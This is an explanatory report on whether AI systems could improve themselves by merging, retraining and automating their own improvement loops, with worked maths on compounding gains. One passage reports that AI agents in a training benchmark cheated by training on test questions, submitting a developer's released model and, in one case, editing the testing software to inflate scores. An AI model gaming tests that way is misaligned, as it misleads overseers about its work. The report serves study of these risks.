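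If the parents always give the same answer to the same question, testers could change their weights slightly instead. *Neural Thickets* (2026) found that many random changes to the weights of a large pretrained model make it better at some task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes at several strengths, kept the best 20 and tested them on fresh questions. For 12 of 18 models, the search found versions that were better at school mathematics, without any merging. MERGEvolve's second phase also relies on random changes, which could explain some of its new answers. The effect may be weaker in MERGEvolve, because *Neural Thickets* found few such improvements around small models.

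The MERGEvolve paper reports neither of these controls for the questions that every parent failed. Its closest test skips the merge and applies the random search to the best parent alone. This version scored 12.90 on MATH, compared with 15.45 for the full method, and 29.80 on DROP, compared with 37.00, so merging evidently helped overall accuracy. But testing the claim requires a count of the questions that every parent failed and this version could answer, which the paper does not give.

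The MMLU scores could also reflect ordinary reshuffling, in which a model gains some borderline questions and loses others. That wouldn't clearly show that it had learned anything. The best parent answered about 529 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and the final model about 535. Since at most 45 of those 535 were new, the final model must have missed at least 38 questions that some parent could answer.

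The results on DROP and MATH are better evidence because neither test gives answer options to guess from. But a second attempt might still succeed by luck, and because DROP requires an exact match, a model might gain there by phrasing its answer in the expected way. MATH also yielded at most 19 new answers. If all of them were genuine, the merged model solved problems that none of its parents did, but it may have done so by combining skills from two parents rather than by learning anything new.

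### Several merged models against repeated attempts by one

AC/DC, a method from Sakana AI, comes with a version of the missing control. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, developed a group of models and a collection of test problems alongside each other:

1. Start with at least three models fine-tuned from the same base, and some problems written by hand.
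2. Merge pairs of models and make small random changes to the results.
3. Test the new models, discard any that produce gibberish, and keep those that solve many problems or solve different problems from the stronger models.
4. At intervals, have a larger language model write new problems, making them harder or easier according to how the group is doing.
5. At the end, pick three or eight models that together solve as many of the problems as possible.

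Dai and colleagues count a benchmark question as covered if at least one model in the final group answers it correctly. This measures what the group can do, not whether one model has all its parents' skills. As a control, they asked an ordinary model from the same family each question three or eight times, with some randomness in its answers. The table shows how much more the merged group covered than the repeated attempts did.

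| Base model | Three models against three attempts | Eight models against eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | -0.45% | -1.04% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.40% | +0.61% |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.49% | +1.54% |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +9.35% | +7.04% |
| Average | +2.45% | +2.04% |

Most of the average comes from DeepSeek V1, the weakest of the four families on these tests. Without it, the averages would be 0.15% and 0.37%. For the other families, merging several models was hardly better than asking one of them several times. If the same were true of MERGEvolve, its parents would have found many of its new answers through repeated attempts.

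The paper's comparison with much larger models is less fair, though the result looks more impressive. Groups of eight covered 10.19% more than a single large model from the same family, but the large model had only one attempt at each question. When the groups had to settle on one answer, they did 0.25% worse than the large model and 7.17% worse than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

Dai and colleagues also give examples of problems that a merged model solved and every baseline missed. On one, a graduate-level physics question, most of the baselines exceeded the limit on answer length, while AC/DC had favoured models that kept their answers short. The merged model finished within the limit, but it may have had no more knowledge of physics than the others.

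Dai and colleagues acknowledge that AC/DC finds new skills mainly by merging models, without the models acquiring new knowledge, so the skills it can find depend on the abilities of the models it starts with. They suggest that random changes to the weights, or further fine-tuning, might overcome this limit.

### More rounds and more parents

Repeating the process could in principle take a system further from its starting models. In EvoGM, the best merged models become the parents for the next round. Jiang and colleagues found that this worked better than a longer search using only the original parents, especially on general knowledge and problems about networks of connected points. In another test, with three models and two tasks, performance kept improving as rounds increased from one to five.

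These gains come from searching the same space more effectively. Suppose the four-model system first averages its planning and laboratory models, then makes a second merge from 70% of the mathematics model's changes and 30% of the programming model's. Averaging the two results gives

$$\theta = \theta_0 + 0.25\,\tau_{\text{plan}} + 0.25\,\tau_{\text{lab}} + 0.35\,\tau_{\text{math}} + 0.15\,\tau_{\text{prog}}$$

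The system could have made this model in one step. Four coefficients still describe the result after any number of such rounds, although a method that sets coefficients separately for each layer would need more.

The limit applies to the weights, but a merged model can still behave in ways that none of its parents did, because a network's answers are not a simple sum of its weights. Facts that no parent had learned would have to come from outside the parents, and the only outside information in a search of this kind is the test scores. Choosing one recipe from 1,000 supplies at most about 10 bits of information ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$), roughly enough to specify one boiling point to the nearest degree between 0 and 1,000. Merging alone should therefore produce very little novelty in the strict sense, although it could still integrate a lot of existing knowledge.

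Adding more parents brings in more knowledge, but with diminishing returns. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merged models, using base models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights and specialists in nine fields of mathematics, science and programming. They measured each model's loss on text kept out of its training, and found that on average it followed

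$$L(k) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{k+b}$$

Here $k$ is the number of parents, $L_\infty$ is the level the loss approaches as parents are added, $A$ sets the size of the possible gain, and $b$ is a small correction. If $b$ is zero, going from one parent to two reduces the loss by $A/2$, while going from five to six reduces it by only $A/30$. In the experiments, the first six specialists gave about 90% of the improvement from all nine.

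Each specialist's changes combine a shared direction with differences of its own. Averaging $k$ specialists keeps the shared part and shrinks the variation from their differences in proportion to $1/k$. Once most of that variation is gone, adding another specialist of the same kind helps little. A larger base model lowers $L_\infty$, the loss approached as more specialists are merged. With nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest base model and 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights.

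Wang, Gu and colleagues found that scores on practical tasks also improved and then levelled off, sometimes after only about three parents. The formula describes averages over random sets of specialists with equal weights, so a search that chooses the parents and coefficients could do better. More varied parents might also help. In the MERGEvolve experiments, ten different specialists gave results 13.58% better on average than ten copies of the best one. But a system would still need a source of useful new parents. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) cautions that publicly shared adapters often come with little documentation, so it is hard to know which are worth using.

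### What retraining can add

Retraining can add information that the original models did not have. For example, if the system measures a material's conductivity in a battery experiment and trains its laboratory model on the result, that model can learn a value that merging could not have revealed. New books, other measurements and conversations with users can also supply new information. The system could then merge or distil the updated model to pass what it learned to the other models.

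Problems with checkable answers are another source of improvement. The mathematics model could attempt thousands of proofs, keep those that a proof checker accepts, and train on them. Genewein and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi in a similar way. It used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, trained the network on the results, and searched again with the improved network. The rules determined which side had won, so the program could learn from its own play without human examples.

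AlphaZero also shows how strict the definition of novelty is. The rules of chess already imply which moves are best, just as the axioms of mathematics imply every theorem that can be proved from them. A system that works out these consequences gains nothing beyond what its starting knowledge implied, but it may still become far more capable. The limit on what merging can bring in is therefore a poor guide to how capable a system can become once it also has search, retraining and a reliable checker.

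Training on its own outputs without such a check can make a system worse. Genewein and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shumailov and others, which found that repeated training on a model's own text leads to stagnation or decline, called model collapse. Suppose a model mentions a rare solvent in one of every 1,000 passages it writes, and its successor trains on 1,000 of those passages. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the solvent, in which case the successor won't learn about it and can't pass it on. Over successive generations, the models lose rare facts this way but keep common ones.

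Later work found that the outcome depends on whether the generated text replaces the original data. In another 2024 study that Genewein and colleagues cite, Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse. In the example, the solvent would remain in the data even if one generation's output omitted it.

A self-recombining system is particularly exposed to this problem if its models learn from one another through distillation. It could guard against this by keeping its original data and experimental records, and by training only on outputs it has checked. Genewein and colleagues think a more capable system might also generate better data through search, simulation and interaction with the world. They therefore think the shortage of human data may slow progress but not necessarily stop it.

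### The abstraction barrier

Even a system with plenty of data might be limited to the concepts it got from people. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from text in which humans have already divided the world into concepts such as force, gene and price. Models are very good at recombining these concepts, but they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. Lerchner argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that a being with experience must first connect those symbols to physical reality.

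The DeepMind report illustrates the idea with a hypothetical modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, merging specialist models descended from it would not help, because the specialists would all have inherited the same limited concepts.

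The thought experiment doesn't show that computation is the obstacle. People who had only the same books didn't discover relativity either, and their successors needed centuries of work with telescopes, clocks and electrical apparatus. The obstacle may instead have been a lack of new observations, which a system could make by running its own experiments. Genewein and colleagues accept that systems might get past the barrier this way, but they note that chemical reactions and biological processes take time. Progress might therefore be limited to the pace of experimental science.

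They also reply that even if the barrier held each AI system near human level, a large collective of them might still far exceed what human organisations can do, because it could divide up problems and work much faster. AI systems have already found mathematical constructions and algorithms beyond what their training contained. These results suggest that a system could discover a great deal without crossing the barrier, but they do not refute the hypothesis, because a new theorem can be built entirely from existing concepts.

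A combined model could be dangerous without developing new concepts, because a harmful project may need only existing knowledge that is normally spread among several specialists. In the four-model system, the laboratory model might know how to make a toxic compound, the planning model how to obtain the ingredients and arrange the work, and the programming model how to run the equipment. A single model with all these skills could guide someone through the whole project without discovering any new chemistry. Computer security offers a less hypothetical example. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found and checked nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that could give an ordinary user much greater control over a machine. Finding such flaws takes skill and persistence, but it doesn't require a fundamentally new understanding of computers.

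The strength of this reply depends on how well integration works. In the test that combined mathematics with programming, even the best merged model failed about five problems in six. That is weak evidence about the most capable systems, since larger models were easier to merge in the scaling experiments. A system could also combine its specialists' skills by having them work together, without merging them.

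## How much of the process a system can run by itself

In nearly every merging experiment described so far, people chose the starting models, supplied the tests and decided when to stop. The argument's third premise is that a system could make those decisions itself. Existing systems carry out most of the individual steps, but in separate projects and usually on small models.

### The steps of one round

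In the four-model example, the planning model underestimates how long laboratory steps take. To correct this without help, the system would have to:

1. Notice the weakness, and trace the failed plans to bad time estimates rather than, say, late deliveries.
2. Choose which models to combine, here the planning and laboratory models.
3. Combine them by merging, routing or distillation.
4. Obtain data, such as records of past experiments.
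5. Retrain the combined model.
6. Test it against the old planning model.
7. Adopt it, or reject it and keep the old one.

Steps 3 and 5 mostly involve running existing software. The test in step 6 deserves more attention, because a system with a misleading test could do everything else well and still get worse each round.

Gong and colleagues write a round of improvement as a formula. In simplified form, it is:

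$$C_t = U_t(S_t, X_t), \qquad \Delta_t = J_t(C_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = F(S_t, \Delta_t)$$

$S_t$ is the state of the system, as before. The updater $U_t$ uses experience $X_t$ to propose a set of changes $C_t$. The evaluator $J_t$ picks one of them, $\Delta_t$, and $F$ applies it. The formula doesn't guarantee that the new state is better than the old one, or specify whether the updater and the evaluator belong to the system or to the people running it.

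### Persistence, scope and loop closure

Gong and colleagues distinguish self-improving systems along three dimensions:

- Persistence is how long a change goes on having an effect, from a single task to later versions of the system.
- Mutable scope is what the system can change, which may include its answers, memory, tools, weights, evaluator or updating procedure.
- Loop closure is how far the system itself generates tasks, obtains feedback, proposes and selects changes, and puts them into effect without outside intervention.

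A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. A chatbot can revise its own draft three times without help, but it keeps nothing from those revisions after the conversation ends. When an engineer retrains a model by hand, the change to its weights lasts, but the model has no part in the decision. The feared system would rank high on all three dimensions. It would make lasting changes to its own models' weights without anyone choosing or approving them.

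An automated search for a merging recipe is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer starts a program like M2N2 in the evening and finds a better merged model in the morning. Nobody intervened overnight, and the new weights can last for years. But the engineer decided that the search was worth running, supplied the starting models and the evaluator, and still has to decide whether to use the result, so the search is automated but not self-directed. If the four-model system started the same search because it had detected that its plans were failing, and then installed the best model, it would have run the whole process itself, even though the algorithm was the same.

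An agent that rewrites its tools but never its weights presents the opposite difficulty. Gong and colleagues mention a coding agent that revises its own orchestration code, the software that manages its work, and reportedly scores better on tests as a result. Such an agent can be fully self-directed within its scope, and it can improve recursively if the revised code changes how it makes the next revision. However, its gains depend on what an unchanged model can do with better tools.

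Saving information to memory may be enough for many purposes. The planning model in the example could correct its schedules by saving a table of drying times to its memory. This would take minutes, and a chemist could read and check the table. Merging in the laboratory model could change up to 70 billion numbers, none of which a reader could interpret.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves and how much of the improvement loop it runs by itself. It describes bounded self-refinement, in which the gains level off and people can evaluate them, as already used in industry, and treats open-ended recursive self-improvement as a separate category.

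### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model helps to change its own weights. A model with 7 billion weights read a short passage and wrote several sets of statements that followed from it. A program fine-tuned the model on each set, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. Further training made the model more likely to write sets like the one that had helped most.

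Before any training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%. Adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%, or 47.0% after the model had practiced writing useful statements for two rounds. Using statements by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that Zweiger and colleagues describe as much larger, gave 46.3%. The small model had learned to write training material that worked about as well for it as GPT-4.1's.

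In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles and ways of varying the examples, such as rotating them. After practice, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The 72.5% comes from only 40 attempts, five on each of eight puzzles. The researchers had also selected puzzles that a human-designed setting could solve, and it solved all of them.

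SEAL automates the step in which the model writes data and retrains on it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that such a "self-edit" could in principle be any code, including code that alters the software around the model. In practice, SEAL restricts self-edits to training data and settings, and a fixed procedure does the rest. People also supply every passage, along with questions that have known answers.

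SEAL's weak point is retaining what it learns. The experiments above tested each edit separately. When Zweiger and colleagues applied edits one after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages. They had included nothing to prevent this, so a version with safeguards might forget less. But a system that changed its planning model hundreds of times this way could lose old skills as fast as it gained new ones.

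### Agents that train other models

SEAL follows a script that people wrote, whereas *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can write the script itself. The agent gets a small pretrained model and has ten hours on a single high-end processor to improve the model's score on one target test. It has internet access but is given no training data or starter code.

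In one run, Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, had to make a 4-billion-weight model better at programming. Claude first tested the model on 20 problems, and it solved none. Claude then searched the web for data and began training the model on about 203,000 examples, but this attempt timed out 38% of the way through. With just under four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of problems. A final attempt, started with 48 minutes left, raised this to 37.3%.

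Scores have risen quickly since that test appeared in March 2026. The November paper *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results, including those of its own system. Each score below is an average across seven tests and four small models, with more weight on the tests where developers' own training raised scores the least.

| Who or what did the training | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
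| Nobody, but with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer, using the model GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| The models' developers | 51.1 |

Scores in the lower part of this range may reflect little more than a formatting fix. A base model often fails because it gives its answer in the wrong form, and Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30 fairly easily by correcting that. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes a model that scored zero on 20 science questions after its first training because it had learned to copy out the instructions. The agent diagnosed the problem and changed the format of the training data. The final model got 30.1% on the full test, where guessing would give 25%. TrainExplorer's 39.0 is higher than Rank and colleagues expected from formatting alone, so it probably reflects better training as well.

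In TrainExplorer, one agent proposes a change, another writes and runs the code, and a third compares the result with the version that was changed. Each round changes only one component so that the third agent can tell what made the difference. The same GLM-5.2 model scored 31.7 in an ordinary coding agent, so the division of labour and the preparation around it added about seven points. People did part of that preparation by collecting over 300 research papers for the system to use. In a test on the smallest base model, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the planning stage that used those papers.

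The developers' models also have a broader range of abilities than the score measures, whereas each agent-trained model has to do well on only one test. *TrainExplorer* reports a score of 92.0 for its system on using software tools, compared with 85.0 for the developers' models, but the developers' models also had to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

The agents were conservative when they could choose their own methods. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on training the model on example answers, and that only Claude models added training by trial and reward. The methods they list do not include merging, although the rules seem to allow an agent to fine-tune several copies of the base model and merge them.

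The agents also cheated. An AI judge flagged 23 cases across five agents, including 12 by Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best average score. Some agents trained on the test questions. One gave up after repeated failures and submitted a finished model that the developers had released. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent edited the testing software to raise its score. The judge may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others, but several agents described what they were doing in comments in their code. In a self-directed loop, this kind of cheating would lead the system to adopt a worse model because its score was inflated.

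### A longer campaign on a larger model

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that entered a public competition to train one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which has 30 billion weights, to solve logic puzzles. The system ran for several weeks, and nobody intervened between the initial set-up and the final entry.

In each of four rounds, eight identical agents each got a copy of the starting model and the standard training code. One agent reran the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of data or a different training schedule. Another agent summarised the round, and a "meta agent" used the summary to rewrite the search plan for the next round.

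The system's competition score rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries when Shi and colleagues wrote their report. They describe this as a single, unrepeated campaign on one model and one kind of task.

In the third round, the system's internal test score jumped from 0.84 to 0.93, mainly because the agents found ways to improve at equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest, but the competition score only rose from 0.84 to 0.85. For the fourth round, the meta agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that might lower them while raising the competition score. The internal score then fell to 0.89, and the competition score rose to 0.86.

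Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system detected that its own measure had become misleading. That is fair, but people had made the discovery easier by writing in the meta agent's fixed instructions that the competition score took priority and that a gap between the two scores was a warning sign. Without an outside score, the system might have kept improving at equation puzzles. The last gain of 0.01 is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

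The system improved its recipes from round to round, but each round started from the same original weights. Shi and colleagues had first tried a design in which specialised agents worked from one another's intermediate results, but it failed. They think unnoticed variation built up along with the intended changes, until nobody could tell which change had helped. A system that recombined its own models would face the same problem, because each new version would start from the previous one.

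The same system also ran from start to finish on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. These runs had no human entry to compare with, so they show only that the process works at those sizes.

### Changing everything except the model

*Recursa* describes a system from Alibaba that learns by editing text, without changing its model's weights. The text consists of the system's instructions, its memory and a set of skills that explain how to do particular jobs. The same model does the tasks and edits the text.

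Its developers tested it on a simulated law firm with 9,288 files. The system first explored the files, wrote a guide to them and practised on tasks it had created. It then worked through 150 training tasks, diagnosed its failures and edited its instructions and skills. It kept an edit only if the edit fixed failures without causing new ones on tasks that had previously gone well. Several copies worked on different topics at once, and a parent agent combined their edits. The paper calls this merging, though it combines documents rather than model weights.

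On 100 tasks not used for learning, the share that the system completed in full rose from 30.0% to 55.0% with one model and from 35.0% to 46.0% with another, without any change to the models' weights. With a single learner and no division into topics, the first model reached only 43.0%.

The version that scored 55.0% on the held-back tasks came from the second of five rounds. The first-round version scored only 48.0% on those tasks, but it had scored higher on the training tasks, with 51.3% against 48.7%. A system choosing between the two by training-task scores alone would have kept the weaker version.

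People supplied the documents, the tasks and the marking criteria. They also corrected 46 criteria that conflicted with the documents or the task instructions. Under one of these, an internal memo counted as evidence but the signed agreement recording the same fact did not. Recursa's agents look for unreliable feedback as they learn, but without people to correct the criteria, the system would have had to recognise that its evaluator was wrong and its own answer was right.

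### Agents that choose what to merge

Unlike these systems, the agent described in *LaMDAgent* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2025) can merge models. It runs on GPT-4o and has a pool of models and datasets. In the main experiment, the pool started with three versions of one 2-billion-weight model, fine-tuned separately for arithmetic, common-sense questions and trivia. In each of 100 rounds, the agent chose either to merge two models with TIES-Merging or to fine-tune one on a dataset. A program carried out the choice, scored the new model and added it to the pool. The agent then wrote itself notes on what to try next.

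The model that did best on practice questions averaged 45.8% over eight tests. Fine-tuning on all the data at once gave 43.9%, and the best direct merge of the three specialists gave 36.3%. Training contributed more than merging. When the agent could only merge, its average on the three main tests dropped from 52.7% to 39.8%, while choosing randomly between merging and training still gave 50.8%. The agent's three best recipes all ended with training on all the data, though two merged models first.

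The agent needed some help from the researchers. In early trials it kept choosing the same action, so they told it to explore. It also tended to favour models named after a skill over those with numbers for names, which in a real system could mean neglecting the newest models. They added an instruction against that too.

Other work automates the choice with less computation. *SimMerge* (2026) trains a small program to predict which models to merge, by which method and in what order, from measures of how similar they are. The order matters because merging the planning and laboratory models and then adding the mathematics model can give a different result from starting with the mathematics model. *BACAM* (2026) adds specialist models one at a time as they arrive, and learns for each one how much each weight of the current merged model can change. People still have to supply the specialist models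 in both cases.

No published system appears to run the whole loop, including recombination, by itself. The table shows who handled each step in four of the systems described above. A dash means the system did not include that step.

| Step | SEAL | A-Evolve-Training | Recursa | LaMDAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a weakness | People | System | System | Partly the system |
| Choose models | – | – | – | System |
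| Combine models | – | – | – | System, by a fixed method |
| Obtain data | System, from people's passages | System | System, plus people's tasks | System, from people's datasets |
| Retrain | System | System | – | System |
| Test | People's questions | People's tests | People's criteria | People's tests |
| Adopt | Fixed rule | System, but only recipes | System | Fixed rule |

LaMDAgent automates the most steps, but it works on models other than GPT-4o, the model that runs it. GPT-4o's weights never change, so the agent gets better at choosing recipes only through its notes. In Feng and colleagues' loop, the models learn from their own joint answers, but people chose the recipe in advance. A developer could try to combine the two designs by letting an agent choose recipes for the models it runs on.

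The time each trial takes would be one obstacle. The agents in these experiments are much more capable than the models they train, which have 4 billion weights or fewer in PostTrainBench and 2 billion in LaMDAgent. SEAL can test an edit in 30 to 45 seconds. If a system worked on its own 70-billion-weight models, its trials would be more like Amazon's, where each result took hours or days.

The evaluator could be a harder obstacle, since people supplied the basis for it in every column of the table. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context, which would let it learn from material nobody had prepared. But if the model misunderstood the passage, its questions would probably contain the same mistake.

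### Automation inside AI companies

Published experiments may lag behind what AI companies do internally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. People still chose most of the goals but often left Claude to find the method. The company said large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about goals.

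In one study, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

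Models' judgement about what to do next appears to be improving. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because of how the moments were picked, and because another Claude model judged the suggestions, the rise is more informative than either figure.

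In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to estimate their output with the model Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true increase was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

These estimates measure how much people produced, not how many decisions Claude made. A researcher could finish four times as many experiments and still choose every one.

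*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Anthropic's account is compatible with this, because people still chose the problem that Anthropic's agents worked on.

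According to Sarma and colleagues, there is no systematic reporting on how much of their research AI companies have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to improvements in new models. A company could therefore let a system merge and retrain its own models without outsiders knowing. The research agents inside these companies already have an insider's access to code, data and models, which is most of what such a system would need.

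## How fast the gains could add up

The argument's fourth premise is that the gains compound quickly. If each round added less than the one before, a company would gain little from letting a system merge and retrain its own models. People who expect fast growth often have two mechanisms in mind. In pooling, many copies of a model learn different things at the same time and then combine what they learned. In compounding, each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker to achieve. Pooling could make a system learn far faster than a person even without compounding.

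### Many copies learning at once

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the case for pooling what copies of an AI system learn. If a system could learn a job by doing it, as a new employee does, its owner could put copies into thousands of different jobs and combine what they learned in a single model. That model would soon know more trades than any person could learn in a lifetime, without having improved its own design.

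A thousand copies of a model that each work for one week collect 1,000 weeks of experience, or about 19 years. People also pool experience by teaching and writing things down, but every new surgeon still needs years of training, while a new copy of a trained model has that model's skills as soon as it starts running.

The number of copies could also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by three. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 11 a year, which they round down to ten because each rate is uncertain. At that pace, a developer able to run 1,000 copies of a model this year could run about 10,000 copies of the same model next year if it used the whole increase to run more copies.

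The simplest form of pooling loses nothing. Genewein and colleagues' point that identical copies can average their updates follows from the way ordinary training works. With $N$ copies, one shared step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of weights that all the copies share, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $g_i$ is the gradient from copy $i$, a list of numbers showing how its errors would change with each weight. If each copy contributes the same amount of experience, the average gradient equals the one a single model would have computed from all of the experience together, because the copies have the same weights. Developers already train large models this way, by splitting each batch of examples among many processors.

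However, the copies have to exchange updates after every step. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full update is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending it over a 10-gigabit connection takes nearly two minutes. That is manageable for a few large updates a day, but it would be very slow for copies in different cities that needed thousands of small ones.

Adding copies that do the same job also brings diminishing returns. Averaging their gradients mainly reduces random error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies. A hundred copies learning the same laboratory procedure would cut that error to a tenth, so they would usually learn much less than 100 times as fast as one copy. Pooling helps most when the copies do different jobs, but then what they learn is also hardest to combine.

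### What pooling would need

To learn on the job, a model needs continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing what it already knew. Most models in use today have fixed weights. With SEAL, the method in which a model writes its own training material, the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. If a thousand copies had the same weakness, each would come back with a new skill but would have forgotten different things.

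Feedback on long jobs is also slow. Sutskever explains in the interview with Patel that, in the simplest form of training by trial and reward, a model learns nothing from a task until it has finished the task and received a score. A copy managing three-month purchasing projects, one after another, would get four scores a year. Pooling results from a thousand copies would give 4,000 scores a year, but the first would still take three months to arrive.

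Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. In chess, losing a piece for nothing signals a bad move long before the game ends. A purchasing model with a good value function could learn from a bad contract the same week it was signed.

Sutskever's larger doubt is that models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to something new. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thinks another student who practised for only 100 hours and also did very well would probably have the better career. If he is right, 1,000 copies might master 1,000 jobs, and the model that combined their skills could still do badly at a new job.

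Interference would grow with the number of jobs. A plain average of 1,000 different sets of changes keeps only a thousandth of each. The system could instead add the changes at full strength. But if all 1,000 were the same size and pointed in unrelated directions, the merged model would be about 32 times as far from the base model as any single copy ($\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$), and merging becomes less reliable with distance.

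The weights of copies that learn separately for months would also drift apart. Averaging gradients is exact only while the copies have identical weights. Once each copy has taken thousands of training steps on its own, combining them is ordinary merging, with all its problems.

Combining the copies every night would keep their weights similar. The laboratory copy would start each morning with weights changed by what the planning copy learned the day before. A person or program would have to test the merged weights every night before the copies went back to work.

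A developer can avoid drift by pooling the copies' records instead of their weights. Each copy saves what it did and what happened as a result, and the developer trains one model on all the records. Developers could do this with current methods, but it takes a full round of retraining, and the records have to leave the places where the copies work, which a hospital or a law firm may not allow.

### When one round changes the next

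Pooling increases how much a system can learn in a round. Growth speeds up over many rounds only if each round's gain is larger than the last.

Suppose the four-model system gains 5 points in its first round, on a scale with no upper limit, and each later round gains $r$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds, the total gain is

$$G_n = 5 + 5r + 5r^2 + \dots + 5r^{n-1} = 5\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

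If $r$ is below 1, the total approaches a limit of $5/(1-r)$. At $r = 0.7$, the gains are 5, 3.5, 2.45 and so on, and the total never passes 16.7 points. At $r = 1$, every round adds 5 points. If $r$ is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

| $r$ | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.9 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 43.9 | 50 |
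| 1.0 | 15.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | None |
| 1.1 | 16.6 | 79.7 | 286.4 | None |

At three rounds, the default in Feng and colleagues' loop, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are only 3 points apart. Ordinary variation between test runs could hide that difference, so a short experiment can't reliably show which kind of growth is under way. By round 20, the 0.9 system would be close to its limit, and the 1.1 system would have gained more than six times as much.

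Pooling by itself does not change $r$. If ten times as many copies raised the first gain from 5 points to 8 and $r$ stayed at 0.7, the total gain would still level off, but at 26.7 points instead of 16.7.

Losses matter as much as gains. Suppose every round adds 5 points of new skill, but the merge destroys 10% of what the system had gained in earlier rounds. The total then follows the row for $r = 0.9$ exactly and levels off at 50 points, even though the system stays equally good at finding improvements. Losses of this size are plausible, since many merges in published experiments lost far more than 10% of a specialist's skill.

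The Amazon system that trained a model for a puzzle competition gives one rough estimate of $r$ in practice. Its competition score rose by 0.04 over the first two rounds and by 0.02 over the next two. The gain halved over two rounds, so $r$ was about 0.7. The system was close to the best human score by then, so it may have had little room left to improve on that test. Each round also started from the same original weights. The figure is therefore weak evidence about a system that builds each version on the one before.

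### How long a round takes

The compounding model measures time in rounds, but people who have to check the system care about days. If merging takes 10 minutes, testing takes six hours and retraining takes three days, one round takes just over 78 hours, and the system completes about two a week.

| Change to the round | Length | Rounds a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 h 10 min | 2.1 |
| Merging takes no time | 78 h | 2.2 |
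| Testing takes half as long | 75 h 10 min | 2.2 |
| Retraining takes half as long | 42 h 10 min | 4.0 |
| Retraining takes a tenth as long | 13 h 22 min | 12.6 |
| No retraining | 6 h 10 min | 27.2 |

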